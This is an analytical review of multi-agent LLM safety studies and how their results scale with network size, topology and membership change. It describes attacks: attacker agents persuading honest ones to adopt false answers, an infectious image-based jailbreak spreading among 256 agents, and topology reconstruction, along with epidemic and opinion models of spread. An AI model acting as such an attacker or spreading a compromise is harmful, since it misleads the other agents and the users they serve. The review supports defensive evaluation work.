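# Extrapolating safety findings from small, fixed agent networks to large, changing ones

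## What small-network studies measure and what changes in a large network

A multi-agent system is a group of language models, called agents, that work on a task by sending one another messages. Each agent has its own instructions, usually some memory, and often tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. Developers build these systems to divide work (one agent plans, another writes code) or to have several agents argue over an answer. The messages can also carry errors and attacks, because each agent uses what it receives in its next step. Safety researchers have studied this mostly in groups of about ten agents or fewer, whose members and connections stay fixed. It is an open question whether their measurements hold for hundreds of agents that join, leave and reconnect while they work.

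### A six-agent star

In one experiment in *NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), six agents, each running OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini, judge whether a factual statement is true. Five are honest. The sixth, the attacker, has instructions to defend the wrong answer as its own opinion and to explain to the others why they are mistaken.

The topology is the pattern of who can message whom, drawn as a graph with agents as nodes. In a chain, each agent is linked only to the agents before and after it. In a complete graph, every agent is linked to every other. In a star, one central agent, the hub, is linked to all the rest. Here the attacker is the hub, and the number of agents, N, is six.

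The agents work in rounds. In the first, each agent answers alone, recording its answer, a reason and a short memory note. In every later round, each agent reads its neighbours' latest answers and reasons, rereads its own, and updates its response. With an attacker in the star network, the accuracy of the five honest agents fell from 95.03 to 66.80 per cent over ten rounds, including the first. The same network without an attacker ended at 92.92 per cent.

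A transcript from a related run, with two attackers in a complete graph, gives an idea of how this happens. The agents were given the statement that the first law of thermodynamics says energy cannot be created or destroyed. An attacker called the statement misleading because it leaves out that energy changes form. An honest agent that had first answered "true" changed its answer in the fourth round, and by the tenth it was repeating the attacker's argument as its own view.

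Yu and colleagues' "star" network needs checking before anyone applies the result elsewhere, because its published measures don't match a plain star, in which the outer agents have no links to each other. Yu and colleagues report an efficiency of 0.833 (the average, over all pairs of agents, of one divided by the distance between them) and an eigenvector centrality of 0.544 for the attacker (a score that is high when a node's neighbours are themselves well connected). A plain six-agent star gives 0.667 and 0.707. A hub whose five outer agents also form a ring gives exactly the published values. If the experiment used that network, the accuracy figure is for a network with ten links rather than the five in a plain star, and an outer agent could pick up the false answer from the hub and again from two neighbours that had already accepted it.

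### The quantities to extrapolate

The failure rate can be the share of answers, agents or runs that go wrong, and this choice determines how the rate changes as the number of agents, N, grows. Yu and colleagues score only the honest agents. If they had also counted the attacker, and it had been wrong every time, the final accuracy of 66.80 per cent would have been 55.7. With one attacker among 100 agents, counting it would lower the figure by less than a point. If each agent fails independently 5 per cent of the time, the share of failing agents is 5 per cent at any size, but the share of runs with at least one failure is 1 − 0.95^N, which is 26 per cent for six agents and over 99 per cent for a hundred. Real agents influence one another, so this formula is not a forecast, but the two ways of counting still give different results.

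Attack studies usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of agents, or of runs, that end in the state the attacker wanted. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a systematization of research on the security of multi-agent systems, found 13 evaluations that compute this rate with different units and conditions for success. It recommends that researchers label the rate "per-run" or "per-message".

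The next quantity is the speed and reach of spread. Speed is the number of rounds a false answer or malicious instruction takes to get to a given share of the agents, and reach is the share it gets to in the end. The reproduction number, borrowed from epidemiology, is the average number of further agents that one compromised agent compromises while nearly all others are still sound. Path length strongly affects these measurements. If a message crosses one link per round, as in the six-agent experiment, ten rounds are ample for a chain of six. In a chain of 100, an attacker at one end can have influenced at most nine other agents by the tenth round, and the average accuracy would look reassuring only because the experiment had stopped. In a star, by contrast, any two agents are at most two links apart, whatever the network's size.

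The last measure is defence effectiveness, the share of attacks that a safeguard stops compared with the share that fail without it. *AgentSafe* (Mao, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes a safeguard that sorts information by security level, checks who sent each message, and moves suspicious content into a separate "junk" memory. The test network had seven agents, one of them an attacker. In tests on data about private social relationships, the safeguard stopped 77.48 per cent of identity-manipulation attacks at the fifth round and 45.83 per cent at the fiftieth. Without it, 30.91 and 23.13 per cent of the attacks failed. A test that ended after five rounds would have given a defence rate more than thirty percentage points higher than the rate at round fifty, even though the network had not changed.

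### More agents, new members, new links

Going from a small fixed network to a large changing one alters several conditions, and they do not have to change together.

An experimenter who adds agents to a network can hold either the number of attackers or their share constant, but not both. One attacker among six agents is a share of 16.7 per cent. Among 100 agents, one attacker is a share of 1 per cent, and keeping the original share takes about 17 attackers. These two versions of the experiment test different things. Adding agents also increases how much each agent reads. In a complete graph, each agent reads five messages a round when there are six agents and 99 when there are 100, so one false message is a much smaller part of what it sees.

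Membership changes when agents join or leave during a run. A network is dynamic if its membership or links change during the run. A newcomer may be hostile, or may inherit memory that an attacker has already corrupted. Removing a compromised agent does not remove what it wrote, and Yang and colleagues point out that the compromise can persist through shared memory, newly created agents or inherited permissions. The share of compromised agents can also change during the run.

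In many newer designs, a program or the agents themselves decide during the run who should talk to whom for the task at hand, which produces a run-time-generated topology. Yu and colleagues instead fix the links before the first round. When agents choose their own links, an attacker can try to influence the topology. In their survey, *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) say that network structure, routing rules and memory sharing determine how fast a compromise spreads and how hard it is to contain. If they are right, rewiring during a run changes the quantity that the small test measured. However, the survey's evidence for this includes *NetSafe*, so the claim partly restates findings from small, fixed networks.

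A network's size and how often it changes are separate properties, so a finding from a small, fixed network could hold in a system of 500 agents whose links never change but fail in a team of six that replaces a member every hour.

### How small the tested systems are

The table below covers eight experiments from four studies, excluding the few runs with a hundred or more agents. Two of the studies have not come up yet. *MAEBE* (Erisken, Gothard and colleagues, 2025) compared the moral judgements of single models with those of groups. *Web Weaver* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack that reconstructs a system's topology from the messages reaching one compromised agent.

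| Experiment | N | Topology | Rounds | Members or links changed during the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, main test | 6 | Chain, cycle, binary tree, star, complete graph | 10 | No |
| Yu and colleagues, further graphs | 6 and 9 | Layered, two-centre star (6); grid (9) | 10 | No |
| Yu and colleagues, added honest agents | Up to 10 | As in the main test | Until answers settled | No |
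| Mao and colleagues, defence over time | 7 | Directed graph with permission levels | 50 | None reported |
| Mao and colleagues, defence by topology | 4 to 10 | Chain, cycle, binary tree, complete graph | Not given with the results | None reported |
| Erisken and colleagues, shared chat | 6 | Every agent sees every message | 4 | No |
| Erisken and colleagues, supervised group | 7 | Star with a supervisor at the hub | 4 | No |
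| Xiong and colleagues, scaling test | 5 to 20 | Various | Until no new agent turns up | None reported |

Only the last row covers networks of more than ten agents, and it concerns the theft of a network's layout, so it provides little evidence about how false answers or malicious instructions spread. Xiong and colleagues compromised one agent in each experiment, so the share of compromised agents fell from 20 to 5 per cent as the network grew from 5 to 20 agents.

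Some of the settings depend on the size of the group. Erisken and colleagues chose their system prompt so that most discussions would reach a single answer within four rounds. That worked with six speakers but might not work with sixty. They also built a new group and shuffled the speaking order for every repetition, but the group did not change during a run. Mao and colleagues go furthest in their conclusions, presenting their results as support for "large-scale, distributed MAS deployments" (MAS means multi-agent systems), although their comparison across topologies stops at ten agents.

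### What the 2026 audit counted

Four studies are too few to support a claim about a whole field. The September 2026 systematization by Yang and colleagues is much broader, covering 197 works. They searched the main security, AI and language-processing venues along with scholarly indexes, and followed citations backwards and forwards. They included systems with at least two separately addressable participants that could affect one another through messages, shared memory, joint decisions or delegated actions, and excluded pipelines whose steps all run inside one participant. The main synthesis draws on the 115 works that had passed peer review or collected at least ten citations by a cutoff date. They use the other 82 mostly to show where the field is going.

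Yang and colleagues individually audited the 44 of the 197 works whose main contribution is a security evaluation. Membership is fixed in 42 of them. The other two, *Agent-BOM* and *When Child Inherits*, allow agents to create more agents, within limits and under a single administrator. Ten of the 44 use deception games or negotiations, and many others use synthetic tasks with preassigned roles. Nearly all begin with the members in place and trust settled, so they offer little evidence on how a stranger gets in, how trust shifts while the agents work, or how an operator revokes access.

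The audit also found that only 18 of the 44 works state an exact number of agents, so readers cannot plot the results of the other 26 against N. Of the 21 works that test a failure a single agent could also show, six include the single-agent comparison. That comparison is the N = 1 point on a scaling curve and takes the fewest resources to run. Without it, a reader cannot tell whether the failure depends on the group.

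The figure of 42 out of 44 covers only membership. The paper gives no such count for links, noting only that many evaluated settings keep their conditions fixed throughout a run, while deployed systems may create agents, reroute messages and revoke permissions during operation. The researchers also did the coding themselves, and they plan to release the underlying material with the final version of the paper. Still, the margin is wide enough that a fair number of coding errors would not overturn the finding.

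### The case for testing small

There are good reasons to test only six agents, the most obvious being that larger networks take much more computation. For one topology and one set of 153 statements, Yu and colleagues needed 27,540 model answers (six agents, ten rounds, three repetitions). With 100 agents, the same design would need 459,000. The number of messages read grows even faster, from 30 to 9,900 per round in a complete graph. Erisken and colleagues analysed a combined total of more than 237,000 responses from single models and from groups of six or seven, yet had the resources to try only two models as supervisor.

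Small networks also let researchers change one thing at a time. Yu and colleagues could remove the attacker, or move it from the hub to the rim, and leave everything else alone. Moving it changed the final accuracy on commonsense questions from 53.54 to 55.46 per cent. In a system of several hundred agents that rewires itself, it is hard to say what would count as the same network with the attacker in a different position.

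The more ambitious defence of small-network studies is that deployed systems are also small. Xiong and colleagues write that practical deployments typically have 2 to 10 agents, so a test with 20 is already well above that range. Yu and colleagues chose six agents because mainstream frameworks use 3 to 10. If this is right, the extrapolation problem largely goes away, at least for size.

The support for this claim is modest. Xiong and colleagues cite four systems from 2024 and 2025, three that automate scientific research and one that looks for software vulnerabilities. Yu and colleagues cite two frameworks from 2023. These examples show how developers designed their systems at the time, but neither paper counts what organisations actually run.

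The defence would fail outright if operators began to run hundreds of agents on one task. It would also fail, less visibly, if small systems became connected, because spread depends on how many agents a message can reach, whoever owns them. Ten teams of ten agents that exchange messages form a network of 100. The attack scenario of Xiong and colleagues is already close to this, with universities that each run their own agents and link them for joint research. The defence would also fail if agents created further agents, because the designer's N would then count only the agents present at the start.

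The argument from size doesn't apply to the other two changes, in membership and in links. A team of eight that changes its members and links during the work is within the range of 2 to 10 agents, but almost none of the 44 audited evaluations tested anything like it.

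## Failure rates when agents are added to a fixed network

The simplest way to enlarge a network is to add agents and change nothing else. The links follow the same pattern, and no agents join or leave during a run. Even then, the failure rate for the same agents can stay flat or rise towards 100%, depending on what it measures.

### Failures per agent and per run

When agents fail independently, adding more of them raises the chance of at least one failure but not the average failure rate. If each agent fails 1 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one failure is 4.9 per cent for 5 agents and 99.3 per cent for 500. Whether that chance or the average rate matters depends on how the system combines the agents' work. One wrong agent among 500 does no harm under a majority vote, but it can break a program if each agent writes one part and the program needs every part.

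*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026), a theoretical paper, considers systems in which every part has to be right. It defines error amplification as the chance that the whole system fails divided by the chance that a single agent fails. With n agents working on separate subtasks and nobody checking them, this ratio is at most n. The paper then adds a hub that sees every agent's output and catches a fixed share of the errors. The benefit of this hub depends on the number of agents. As an illustration, suppose each agent fails independently 1 per cent of the time and the hub catches nine errors out of ten. With 5 agents, the hub cuts the chance of system failure from 4.9 to 0.5 per cent. With 500 agents, the chance falls from 99.3 to 39 per cent. A developer who measured the tenfold improvement on 5 agents and expected the same on 500 would get only about a 2.5-fold improvement, even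 though the hub catches the same share of errors in both systems.

The bound assumes that agents fail independently. Copies of one language model do not, even before they exchange any messages. They have the same weights and training data, and often most of the same instructions, so they tend to have the same misconceptions. In the extreme case, all copies fail on the same 1 per cent of tasks, and the chance of at least one failure is 1 per cent for both 5 agents and 500. An average failure rate of 1 per cent is therefore compatible with almost any failure rate per run. A majority vote also no longer helps when all the copies give the same wrong answer.

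The *NetSafe* experiments give some idea of how strong this dependence can be. *NetSafe* gave all honest agents the same model and the same opening question at temperature 0, a setting at which a model nearly always produces its most likely answer, so their first answers were nearly identical. Six such agents in a complete graph, with no attacker, started at 86.87 per cent accuracy on school maths problems and reached 89.38 per cent after ten rounds of discussion. If five agents made independent errors and each was right 87 per cent of the time, a majority vote among them would be right 98 per cent of the time. The gain of 2.5 points is about what one would expect if the agents had most of their errors in common, although discussion differs from voting and some agents may have failed to recognise a better answer when they read one.

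As agents are added, a network can pass a test that keeps the number of attackers constant but fail one that keeps their share constant, or the reverse. The first test shows whether a single attacker can sway a large group, and the second shows whether a flaw that affects one in six agents does more damage in a larger group.

### Five topologies and three kinds of question

Yu and colleagues ran their six-agent experiment with GPT-4o-mini on five topologies and three sets of questions: 153 true-or-false facts, 127 commonsense questions with five choices, and 113 school maths problems. The table gives the honest agents' accuracy in the tenth round, averaged over three runs, with zero, one and two attackers among the six.

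| Topology | Facts: 0 / 1 / 2 attackers | Commonsense: 0 / 1 / 2 attackers | Maths: 0 / 1 / 2 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 93.68 / 84.18 / 81.37 | 65.75 / 65.35 / 63.58 | 87.61 / 83.72 / 82.74 |
| Cycle | 91.83 / 78.17 / 71.73 | 64.30 / 61.42 / 55.31 | 88.79 / 83.89 / 79.65 |
| Binary tree | 92.59 / 75.03 / 63.40 | 62.86 / 57.48 / 42.13 | 87.61 / 83.01 / 68.14 |
| Star | 92.92 / 66.80 / 57.03 | 66.67 / 53.54 / 38.98 | 89.38 / 84.78 / 73.23 |
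| Complete graph | 93.46 / 80.39 / 58.50 | 63.78 / 58.27 / 40.87 | 89.38 / 85.84 / 73.45 |

On facts and commonsense questions, the chain is the safest topology and the star the least safe, with either one or two attackers. On maths with one attacker, the complete graph is the safest and the star is second, but all five topologies are within three points of each other. The paper reports a variance between runs of around 10⁻³. If that is on a scale from 0 to 1, as seems likely, the standard deviation is about three points, so the maths ranking with one attacker may be due to chance.

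A second attacker has a much larger effect. In the complete graph, accuracy on facts drops from 80.39 to 58.50 per cent, while the chain loses less than three points. On maths, the complete graph falls from first place to third. With five attackers, its maths accuracy is 44.25 per cent, and this "average" covers only one honest agent, which reads five false answers every round. Yu and colleagues write that the chain had the highest maths accuracy at five of the six attacker counts. Their tables don't support this, because the chain is behind the cycle, the star and the complete graph both with no attacker and with one.

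The complete graph probably loses its advantage because every honest agent reads every attacker's answer directly. With one attacker, each honest agent reads four honest answers and one false one. With two attackers, every honest agent reads three honest answers and two false ones at the same moment. An attacker at the end of a chain has only one neighbour and reaches the rest through honest agents, any of which may reject the false answer and pass on the right one.

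The main test put the attacker at the end of the chain but at the centre of the star, so the attacker's position might explain some of the difference between the two. Yu and colleagues checked this on the commonsense questions. Moving the attacker to second place in the chain changed the result from 65.35 to 67.50 per cent, and moving it from the centre of the star to the rim changed the result by about two points. The chain and the star differ by about twelve points, so position explains little of the gap in these runs.

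The choice of model matters more than the topology. With Claude 3 Haiku, an older, small model from Anthropic, accuracy on facts fell to 28.57 per cent in the chain and 9.43 per cent in the star. Guessing on a true-or-false question gives 50 per cent, so most honest agents must have adopted the attacker's answer. GPT-4o-mini scored 56 points higher in the same chain, while its own accuracy differed by 17 points between the best and worst topologies. For Claude 3 Haiku, the chain was again the safest and the star the least safe, but the binary tree moved from fourth place to second.

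Results for one kind of harmful content don't carry over to another either. When the attacker defended a stereotype instead of a false fact, the honest GPT-4o-mini agents ended with at least 99.81 per cent accuracy in every topology. Yu and colleagues call such systems almost impervious to this attack. In the same test with Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, accuracy in the chain fell from 96.22 to 69.27 per cent. In a third test, the researchers surrounded one honest GPT-3.5-Turbo agent with five attackers whose instructions overrode their safety training. The honest agent's output had a toxicity score of 0.097, compared with an average of 0.920 for the attackers.

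These reversals limit how far a ranking of topologies can be generalised. The chain was safer than the star for two kinds of question, two attacker counts and, on factual questions, two models, so there is some reason to expect that result to hold elsewhere. The complete graph's rank changed most, ranging from first to fourth depending on the task and the number of attackers. Its first place on maths with one attacker is therefore weak evidence for choosing it for a larger system.

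If a graph measure could predict safety, many of these runs would be unnecessary. Yu and colleagues tried three: the network's efficiency, the attacker's eigenvector centrality, and the share of agent pairs whose shortest connecting path includes an attacker. They ranked the five topologies by each measure and compared each ranking with the ranking by final accuracy, using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. Averaged over the three tasks, the correlations were 0.067, −0.567 and 0.367. They concluded that such measures reflect actual safety poorly.

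No measure worked on all three tasks, but centrality worked well on two, which the averages obscure. A more central attacker should do more damage, so centrality predicts well when its correlation with accuracy is close to −1. The correlation was −0.90 on both facts and commonsense questions, where centrality ranked the topologies correctly except for a tie between the cycle and the complete graph. It was 0.10 on maths, where the topologies hardly differed. The published signs are also inconsistent. Recalculating the correlation for the path measure on facts from the printed values gives −0.70, but the paper reports 0.70. Five topologies are too few to establish a general rule, but centrality deserves a test on larger networks because its predictions depend on the network's shape. In a complete graph, each agent's centrality is one divided by the square root of N, so it falls from 0.41 with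 six agents to 0.10 with 100, while at the centre of a plain star it is 0.71 at every size.

### Adding honest agents

Yu and colleagues kept one attacker and raised the number of honest agents to seven and then nine, using the facts. They report that accuracy in the binary tree rose from 78.17 to 83.94 per cent, then fell to 82.57. In the star it fell from 75.03 to 74.88 and then to 71.1 per cent. They call this a "Security Bottleneck", meaning that adding honest agents helps only a little and, past some point, hurts.

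The labels on these two series are doubtful. The "star" series starts at 75.03 per cent, but in the main results for five honest agents that is the binary tree's value, and the star's is 66.80. The "binary tree" series starts at 78.17, which is the cycle's value. The binary tree's results may have been labelled "star" and the cycle's labelled "binary tree". If so, the declining series belongs to the binary tree, and nobody has shown that adding agents harms the star. If only the starting value is wrong, the star went from 66.80 to 74.88 to 71.1, and four extra honest agents made it safer overall. The drop from 74.88 to 71.1 is also not much larger than the likely spread between runs. Under either explanation, adding honest agents produced no large and steady gain over this small range.

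Mao and colleagues provide a second size test in their study of the AgentSafe safeguard, with 4 to 10 agents in four topologies. They compared the agents' output with the true private information and reported the cosine similarity, which measures how close two texts are in meaning, here on a scale up to 100. A higher score means that more information leaked, but it isn't a failure rate because it doesn't give the number of attacks that succeeded.

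Mao and colleagues state that similarity without the safeguard rises notably as agents are added, citing the chain's rise from 54.46 with 4 agents to 70.42 with 10. The values in between make this less convincing, since the chain scored 72.36 with 5 agents and 50.18 with 8. The binary tree went from 59.51 to 58.23 over the same range. Averaged over the four topologies, similarity stays between 55 and 60 from 4 to 8 agents, then jumps to 70 with 9 and drops to 65 with 10. There may be a rise, but adding one agent to the cycle changed its score by 27 points, so nobody could extend the curve to 100 agents with any confidence. With the safeguard on, scores range from 33 to 48 and show no clear trend with size.

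### How opinions settle in the Friedkin–Johnsen model

Small experiments of this kind cannot show what happens at 100 agents unless something connects the two sizes. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, propose a model from sociology for the purpose. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published it in 1990 to describe how people in a group revise their opinions. Each agent's next opinion is a weighted average of its starting view, its current opinion and the opinions of its neighbours:

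b_i(t+1) = γ·s_i + (1 − γ)·[α·b_i(t) + (1 − α)·Σ_j w_ij·b_j(t)]

Here b_i(t) is the opinion of agent i after round t, for example the probability it gives to the attacker's answer, and s_i is its starting view. Its stubbornness, γ, is the weight it always keeps on that starting view, and α is the share of the remaining weight that goes to its current opinion. The weights w_ij divide agent i's attention among its neighbours and add up to 1. An attacker has γ = 1, so its opinion never changes.

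The following example is an illustration and does not come from Abedini and colleagues. Honest agents start at 0 and one attacker stays at 1. In every round, each honest agent puts weight 0.1 on its starting view and 0.9 on the plain average of its neighbours, so γ = 0.1 and α = 0. In a complete graph, an honest agent has N − 1 neighbours, of which one is the attacker and N − 2 are honest. Once opinions have settled at some value x, that value must satisfy

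x = 0.9 × (1 + (N − 2)x) / (N − 1), which gives x = 0.9 / (0.1N + 0.8).

The table shows this value and the results of the same calculation for other arrangements.

| Arrangement | N = 6 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph, one attacker | 0.64 | 0.083 | 0.009 |
| Complete graph, about one attacker for every six agents | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Star, attacker at the centre | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
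| Star, attacker on the rim (opinion of the other outer agents) | 0.46 | 0.041 | 0.004 |
| Complete graph, one attacker, all weight on neighbours | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The six-agent complete graph with one attacker has a failure rate of 0.64, whether attackers are measured by number or by share. With 100 agents, the same network is nearly safe if there is still one attacker, but its failure rate is almost as high as before if there are 17, which is about the same share as one in six. In a star with the attacker at the centre, adding outer agents doesn't change the failure rate, because each outer agent reads only the centre.

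In the last row, honest agents have no attachment to their starting view, and a single attacker wins at every network size, but takes longer as N grows. Each round closes 1/(N − 1) of the remaining distance. After ten rounds, the honest agents have reached 0.89 in a network of 6 but only 0.10 in a network of 100. The larger network needs about 68 rounds to get halfway. As with a long chain, stopping after ten rounds would make the large network look safe, even though both networks end in the same place.

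The example also assumes that an agent divides its attention equally, so each of 99 neighbours gets about 1 per cent. Abedini and colleagues also work out the case in which the attacker keeps a fixed share of everyone's attention as the network grows. If that share is one fifth, as it would be with equal attention in a network of six, the honest agents in the example settle at 0.64 at every N, so a larger network gives no extra protection. Experiments are needed to show which assumption is closer to the truth for language models reading a hundred messages. A confident, well-argued message could get more than an equal share of attention, and a message in the middle of a very long input could get less.

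Abedini and colleagues count an attacker as having taken over when its starting view makes up more than half of the group's final average opinion, including the attacker's own. With equal attention and the numbers above, one attacker takes over a complete graph of up to 11 agents but fails with 12 or more. A researcher who tested every size from 3 to 11 would see a takeover each time and have no sign that the result changes at 12. The threshold depends on the weights, and with more stubborn agents it would be lower.

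### Tests of the model on language models

Abedini and colleagues tested the model with six language models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, in stars and complete graphs of 4, 6 and 8 agents. Each network included one attacker. The agents answered 100 commonsense questions and 100 questions about which software tool suits a request, and in every round each agent reported a probability for each answer. The researchers later fitted the equation's parameters to these probabilities; the agents did not use the equation themselves.

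The model fitted the data closely, with the share of variation it explained (R²) ranging from 0.851 for the smallest language model to 0.982 for Gemini 3 Flash. With parameters fitted only on the opening answers and the first seven rounds, R² for predictions of rounds eight to ten was between 0.766 and 0.968. This second test is easier than it sounds, because opinions in these networks usually settle in under ten rounds, so late rounds resemble the rounds just before them. Both tests also fit and evaluate the model on the same network. To support extrapolating to larger networks, parameters fitted on a four-agent network would have to predict the behavior of an eight-agent one.

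The model's ranking of attacker positions also matches the experimental results. Abedini and colleagues define the attack success rate as the share of honest agents that start with the right answer and end with a wrong one, on questions that all honest agents get right without an attacker. With six agents, the rate was 0.65 for an attacker at the centre of a star, 0.33 in a complete graph, and 0.24 for an attacker on the rim of a star. The difference between centre and rim is far larger than the two points that Yu and colleagues found. The published measures of their "star" suggest that its outer agents also formed a ring. If so, an attacker on the rim had three neighbours instead of one, which may explain the smaller difference.

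Increasing the network from 4 to 8 agents generally lowered the attack success rate in the five language models on which Abedini and colleagues tested network size. The attacker's share also fell, from 25 to 12.5 per cent, so this result supports the equation's prediction for a fixed number of attackers but does not test its prediction for a fixed share. The success rate fell least when the attacker was at the centre of the star, as expected, but it still fell. The equation does not explain this drop, since an outer agent reads only the centre. Perhaps the attacker writes less persuasive messages when it has to rebut seven agents instead of three, which an equation with fixed weights cannot capture.

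The result may not contradict the "Security Bottleneck" of Yu and colleagues, although it seems to, because there is doubt about their labels and the differences are small. Neither study used more than ten agents. Abedini and colleagues list adding honest agents as one of three ways to make a network safer, along with making agents more stubborn and reducing trust in likely attackers. The argument for large networks depends on equal attention, which they did not test at large sizes, and they leave larger populations to future work.

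### Errors without an attacker

Most errors in working systems occur without an attacker, and experiments on these errors have used many more agents. The largest are in *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024), which introduced MacNet, a system that organises "over a thousand agents" to improve a piece of work step by step. The work moves through a network without loops, so an agent never receives feedback from those that come after it. At each link, one agent criticises the current version and the next agent revises it. Only the revised version is passed on, not the discussion behind it, which keeps each agent's input from growing with the square of the network's size.

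The count of a thousand agents includes the critics, one for every link. A fully connected network with 45 positions has 990 links, so it already has 1,035 agents. A MacNet of a thousand agents can therefore have far fewer positions than a complete graph of a thousand agents in the sense used so far.

The MacNet paper measured output quality on four benchmarks: general knowledge questions, short programs, larger software projects, and sentences that had to contain given words. All agents ran GPT-3.5. As the network grew, quality followed an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then faster, then levelling off. This is evidence that a large network of a suitable design can keep producing good work, but not that it stays safe, because the experiments had no attacker and did not count harmful outputs. A better average can also hide worse results on one task. In MacNets with about four positions, five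 of the six topologies beat a single step-by-step reasoner on average quality, but the single reasoner solved 61 per cent of the short programming tasks, while the six topologies solved between 37 and 55 per cent.

*AgentsNet* (2025) found the opposite trend with 20 to 100 agents. It gave Gemini 2.0 Flash agents five coordination problems, such as choosing a leader or picking colours so that no two neighbours share one. The number of rounds grew with the longest distance between any two agents, so that messages had time to cross the network. The share of problems solved fell smoothly as the network grew, to nearly zero at 100 agents.

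The two results may differ partly because the tasks define failure differently. In MacNet, later agents can repair an early mistake, and the score measures one final product. In the colouring problem, two neighbours with the same colour make the whole solution fail, however well the other agents did. If every agent had to be right and each was right 97 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the group would succeed 54 per cent of the time with 20 agents and 5 per cent of the time with 100. Some of the decline in *AgentsNet* could therefore occur without any agent getting worse, although coordinating over longer distances is probably harder as well.

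*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that errors grow 17.2-fold when agents work independently and 4.4-fold when a central agent coordinates them. These much-quoted figures seem to show that a system's architecture strongly affects its errors. The study compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using nine models and the same computing budget for each system. In the independent teams, an aggregator joined the agents' outputs without comparing them. In the centralised teams, an orchestrator assigned the work and checked the results.

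Kim and colleagues define the factors 17.2 and 4.4 as measures of the extra computational work that coordination failures cause, estimated from the text the agents produce, not as ratios of failure rates. They separately report the team's error rate divided by the single agent's, which is only about 1.1 to 1.3. A ratio of 17.2 would be impossible on most of these tasks. On PlanCraft, a planning benchmark set in Minecraft, the single agent failed 43 per cent of the time, so even a team that always failed would have a ratio of 2.3. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* compares the two factors with its bound on failure probabilities, but their definitions do not support that comparison.

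The plain error ratio also depends heavily on the task. On PlanCraft, independent teams succeeded 17.0 per cent of the time and the single agent 56.8 per cent, so the teams failed 1.9 times as often. On a financial analysis benchmark, centralised teams succeeded 63.1 per cent of the time and the single agent 34.9 per cent, so the teams failed 0.57 times as often.

None of these figures describes what happens as a team grows. The 260 configurations in the main comparison are all combinations of model, architecture and benchmark, so team size is not a separate variable. Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the results, and it explains a little over a third of the variation in performance on data it was not fitted to. It is better at choosing between architectures, picking the best one in 87 per cent of held-out cases. A developer could put some trust in its choice of architecture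 for a similar task, but much less in the failure rate it predicts.

The results suggest one problem that would get worse as a team grows. Kim and colleagues gave a team the same total budget as a single agent, so each member of a larger team has fewer steps. In one PlanCraft example, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted the object. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting, although only the crafting needed its own agent. The messages between them used up budget that the single agent spent on the task. This loss should grow if a developer adds agents without adding budget, but if the budget grows too, a large system need not do as badly as the small tests suggest.

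## How fast and how far a compromise spreads

A single attacker that repeats its case can mislead its neighbours, but a compromise does more damage if every agent that accepts it also passes it on. The number of sources then grows with the number of compromised agents, as in an epidemic. In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) gave an equation for this process among agents that talk in random pairs, and later studies of spread have built on it.

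### The equation for random pairs

In each round, the N agents split at random into pairs, and one agent in each pair asks a question that the other answers. A carrier is an agent that holds the compromise in its memory, and c is the fraction of agents that are carriers. A carrier can pass on the compromise only when it asks the question, and a partner that isn't already a carrier then becomes one with probability β. Each carrier also recovers with probability γ per round, for instance because newer material pushes the compromise out of its memory.

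The chance that a given pair has a carrier asking and a sound agent answering is c(1 − c). With N/2 pairs, a round produces Nβc(1 − c)/2 new carriers on average, while Nγc carriers recover. Dividing by N gives the change in the share per round:

c(t+1) − c(t) = β·c(1 − c)/2 − γ·c

While carriers are rare, 1 − c is close to 1, and the share of carriers, c, changes by a factor of about 1 + β/2 − γ per round. The outbreak grows if β is greater than 2γ and dies out otherwise. A growing outbreak levels off at c = 1 − 2γ/β, where new cases and recoveries balance. With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, 75 per cent of the agents end up as carriers.

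The same result follows from the reproduction number, R. A carrier produces β/2 new carriers a round while nearly all other agents are sound, and it remains a carrier for 1/γ rounds on average, so R is β/(2γ). R is 4 in the example and 1 at the threshold, β = 2γ.

The threshold and the final level don't depend on the number of agents, N, because each agent talks to one partner per round regardless of the network's size. If a real system works this way, β and γ measured on a small network should also hold for a large one, and N only affects how long the spread takes.

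### Time to reach half the agents

To find the time, treat the rounds as continuous and set γ to 0. The ratio of carriers to sound agents, c/(1 − c), then grows in proportion to e^(βt/2). It starts at 1/(N − 1) with one carrier and is 1 when half the agents are carriers, so reaching half takes

t = (2/β) ln(N − 1)

rounds. The table gives this time for β = 1, the result of stepping the original equation forward round by round, and the time for a chain in which the compromise starts at one end and always crosses one link per round.

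| N | Random pairs, formula | Random pairs, round by round | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 100 | 9 | 11 | 49 |
| 1,000,000 | 28 | 34 | 499,999 |

The formula slightly overestimates how fast the compromise spreads because it assumes new carriers can pass it on before their first round is over. Whether one uses the formula or counts round by round, the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of N. Gu and colleagues point out that a billion agents would take only about 14 more rounds than a million (17 when counted round by round).

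In a chain, the time a compromise takes to spread grows in proportion to N. With six agents, the chain is slightly faster than random pairs, taking two rounds instead of three or four. Nobody could guess from that result that the chain would be thousands of times slower with a million agents. Each carrier in a chain also has only one sound neighbour to pass the compromise to, so R cannot exceed 1, and any chance of failure at each link eventually stops the spread.

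### What Agent Smith ran

The main experiments used 256 agents running LLaVA-1.5, an open model that reads images and text. One agent started with a manipulated image in its memory. Gu and colleagues counted an agent as infected in a round if it produced exactly the harmful text the image was meant to trigger. The infected share reached 90 per cent after 16 to 19 rounds, depending on the version of the attack and how varied the conversations were. The equation with β = 1 and γ = 0 gives 17 rounds.

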